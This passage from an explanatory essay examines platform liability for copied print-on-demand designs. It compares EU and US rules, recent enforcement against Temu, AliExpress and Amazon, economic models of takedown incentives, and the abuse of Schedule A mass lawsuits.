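The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to follow certain procedures whether or not a court would hold them liable for a listing, though it keeps a safe harbor for hosting companies and forbids governments to impose a general duty to monitor users. The US INFORM Consumers Act, in force since June 2023, requires much less of platforms.

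| | EU Digital Services Act | US INFORM Consumers Act |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | A way to report any illegal content, and a decision on each report | A way to report suspicious activity by high-volume sellers |
| Identity checks | All business sellers | Sellers with at least 200 sales and $5,000 in revenue in a year |
| Repeat offenders | Suspension, after a warning, of users who often post manifestly illegal content | Suspension only for not supplying the required information |
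| Small platforms | Must handle complaints, but exempt from the other two duties | No exemption |
| Maximum penalty | 6% of worldwide annual turnover | Over $50,000 a violation |

A copier can stay under INFORM's thresholds by splitting sales across several accounts. At $25 a shirt, a shop reaches both limits at 200 shirts, so someone could sell 1,000 copied shirts a year through six accounts without reaching them. Buyers see a seller's name and address only once the seller's annual revenue reaches $20,000, or 800 shirts. The Act also regulates sellers, and American courts disagree on whether the seller of a Redbubble shirt is the uploader or the company. Still, the bank details the Act requires could help platforms keep banned sellers out, as payment details did at SunFrog.

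The DSA gives the illustrator more help than the DMCA does. A marketplace must show buyers a business seller's name, address and contact details, so she may be able to find out whom to sue. Platforms must also suspend users who often post manifestly illegal content, and they can't opt out of this duty by giving up a safe harbor, as they can under the DMCA. But "manifestly" probably excludes most copied drawings, because an employee can't recognize them as copies without seeing the original. The DSA also requires platforms to stop processing complaints from people who often send manifestly unfounded ones.

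The largest platforms must also assess and reduce the risk that illegal products spread on their sites. In July 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Temu had broken this duty. Test purchases by the Commission suggested that shoppers were very likely to come across products that broke EU rules, such as baby toys and small electronics. The Commission also criticized Temu's risk assessment for relying on general industry information instead of facts about Temu's marketplace. A month earlier it had reached a preliminary view that AliExpress failed to properly apply its penalties to sellers who repeatedly posted illegal content.

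Unlike a lawsuit over who is responsible for one shirt, these cases concern how the whole site performs. A regulator can also demand internal figures that outsiders lack, so the Commission could ask how often copied designs reappear. But it has understandably put dangerous toys ahead of copied drawings, and most POD companies are too small to be covered by this part of the law. The Consumer Federation of America's *Unsafe and Online* reports that unsafe products persist on marketplaces in the EU as well as in Britain and the United States.

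American safety regulators have more power over marketplaces than copyright owners do. In November 2026 a federal court in Maryland backed the Consumer Product Safety Commission's orders against Amazon over more than 400,000 hazardous products that Amazon had stored and shipped for outside sellers. Amazon was responsible because it handled the goods, and Congress could apply the same approach to companies that print copied designs.

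### The case for liability and the case against it

Rights holders have a strong argument that platforms can find copies with less work than artists can. A platform can see every upload, account and payment, while an artist can see only public pages. Suppose 10,000 artists each spent 15 minutes a week searching for copies, which adds up to 2,500 hours a week. If software compared each day's 10,000 uploads with one design from each artist, one employee could check the ten or so false matches in 20 minutes a day. Real matches would take more time, and the software would miss most redrawn knockoffs, but it would save artists a lot of searching for other copies. The platform also earns money from copies, so it is not obvious why artists should do this work unpaid.

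Rights holders also ask for measures other than lawsuits. Watts (2026), in *U.S. Chamber Comment*, urges US trade officials to recognize platforms that combine seller verification with human and AI detection. Watts also cites an OECD estimate that counterfeit and pirated goods were worth up to $467 billion in 2021, or 2.3% of world trade. The estimate covers cross-border trade, so we can learn little from it about shirts printed in the buyer's own country.

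Platforms and speech advocates answer that a company facing damages will delete any doubtful listing, because it earns little from each one and bears none of the loss when a lawful parody, a piece of fan art or a small seller's best design is removed. Goldman argued in 2021 that an earlier SHOP SAFE bill would eliminate online marketplaces. Some academics also defend the Supreme Court's ruling, including Cotropia and Gibson (2026), who call it "a welcome corrective" in *Getting Online Copyright Right*.

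A simple calculation suggests that both sides are right, but about different listings. Suppose a listing earns the platform *m* a year and infringes with probability *q*, and the platform expects to pay *L* if it does. Deleting the listing is cheaper than keeping it when *q* × *L* exceeds *m*, that is, when *q* exceeds *m*/*L*. Statutory damages for copyright start at $750 a work. At that minimum, if *m* is $2 and the owner is certain to sue, the platform should delete any listing with more than a 1 in 375 chance of infringing. If only one wronged illustrator in 100 would sue, *L* falls to $7.50 and the threshold rises to 27%. A platform acting in its own interest would therefore delete parodies of Disney characters that are almost certainly lawful and leave up herons that are quite likely to be copies.

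A platform could check a doubtful design instead of deleting it, but a two-minute check by a reviewer paid $20 an hour costs 67 cents, and most designs earn nothing. New and little-known artists would probably lose the most listings, because their designs have no sales to justify a check.

*Holding Platforms Liable*, by Xinyu Hua and Kathryn Spier, models a platform with harmful and safe sellers. Platform liability adds nothing if harmful sellers can pay for the damage they do, because suing them is enough. If they can't pay, making the platform cover some of the harm gives it a reason to charge more to join and to look for harmful sellers. The best share for the platform to cover may be less than the full harm. A copier with a disposable account and an invented name is much like a seller who can't pay.

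*Platform Liability and Innovation*, by Doh-Shin Jeon, Yassine Lefouili and Leonardo Madio, is closer to the problem of copied designs because it deals with products that infringe intellectual property. Removing these products protects original creators from competition, so more people create. But buyers may leave if the site has fewer cheap products, and the creators then lose customers. Liability tends to help when removing products attracts many creators and drives away few buyers. Nobody has measured either effect on a POD site. An illustrator's customers might stay for her drawings, while people looking for a cheap joke shirt could easily go elsewhere.

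Both models focus on catching harmful sellers and largely leave out the lawful work that a cautious platform deletes. They also assume that someone can establish whether a design infringes. That is close enough to true for exact copies, but disputes over knockoffs are often about whether they infringe at all. These limits favor starting with narrow liability rules, such as one that makes a platform pay when a file it has already removed goes back on sale unchanged. The platform would need only file or image matching to comply, and honest artists would rarely trigger the rule.

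### Suing hundreds of sellers at once

In *Cox*, Thomas acknowledged that suing infringers one at a time "does little to stem the tide". Some brands and artists therefore sue them in bulk. The owner files one complaint, often in federal court in Chicago, against a long list of online shops attached as "Schedule A". The owner asks the judge to keep the case sealed and to order marketplaces to freeze the sellers' accounts before the sellers know about it. Most sellers settle or never appear, and the owner can collect a default judgment from the frozen money.

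Filing one federal lawsuit against 200 sellers costs $405, or about $2 per seller, while filing 200 separate suits would cost $81,000. The freeze also deters copiers more than a takedown does, because the seller risks the shop's whole balance rather than one listing. If 200 shops each had $500 in their accounts, a plaintiff could recover up to $100,000, enough to interest a lawyer in a case that few illustrators could afford to bring against one shop.

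The same features make the suits easy to abuse. In a 2023 essay, Goldman called the practice the "SAD Scheme", for Schedule A Defendants, and concluded that it had affected hundreds of thousands of merchants, mainly in China. Emoji Company, a frequent plaintiff, owns trademark registrations for the word "emoji" and has sued long lists of sellers, some of whom had used the word to describe a product. Suppose an honest seller has $3,000 frozen and the plaintiff offers to settle for $1,000. Hiring an American lawyer would probably cost more than the settlement, so the seller pays whether or not the claim is valid. The freeze stops the whole business before the seller can respond, whereas a DMCA notice removes one listing and lets the seller reply.

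Some judges have become skeptical of mass lawsuits against online sellers. In August 2025 Judge John Kness in Chicago concluded that the usual combination of sealed filings, freezes without notice and hundreds of unrelated defendants in one case was generally improper. Amazon has objected to court-ordered transfers of money in more than a dozen trademark cases. In 2026 it told a Chicago judge that it had found Chinese-language videos in which an operator describes using federal lawsuits to get money out of frozen seller accounts, according to Law360's *Amazon Says Chinese Videos Reveal TM Suit Payout Scheme*. If Amazon is right, some of the plaintiffs were working for the sellers they sued, and the court orders returned money to those sellers that Amazon had withheld.
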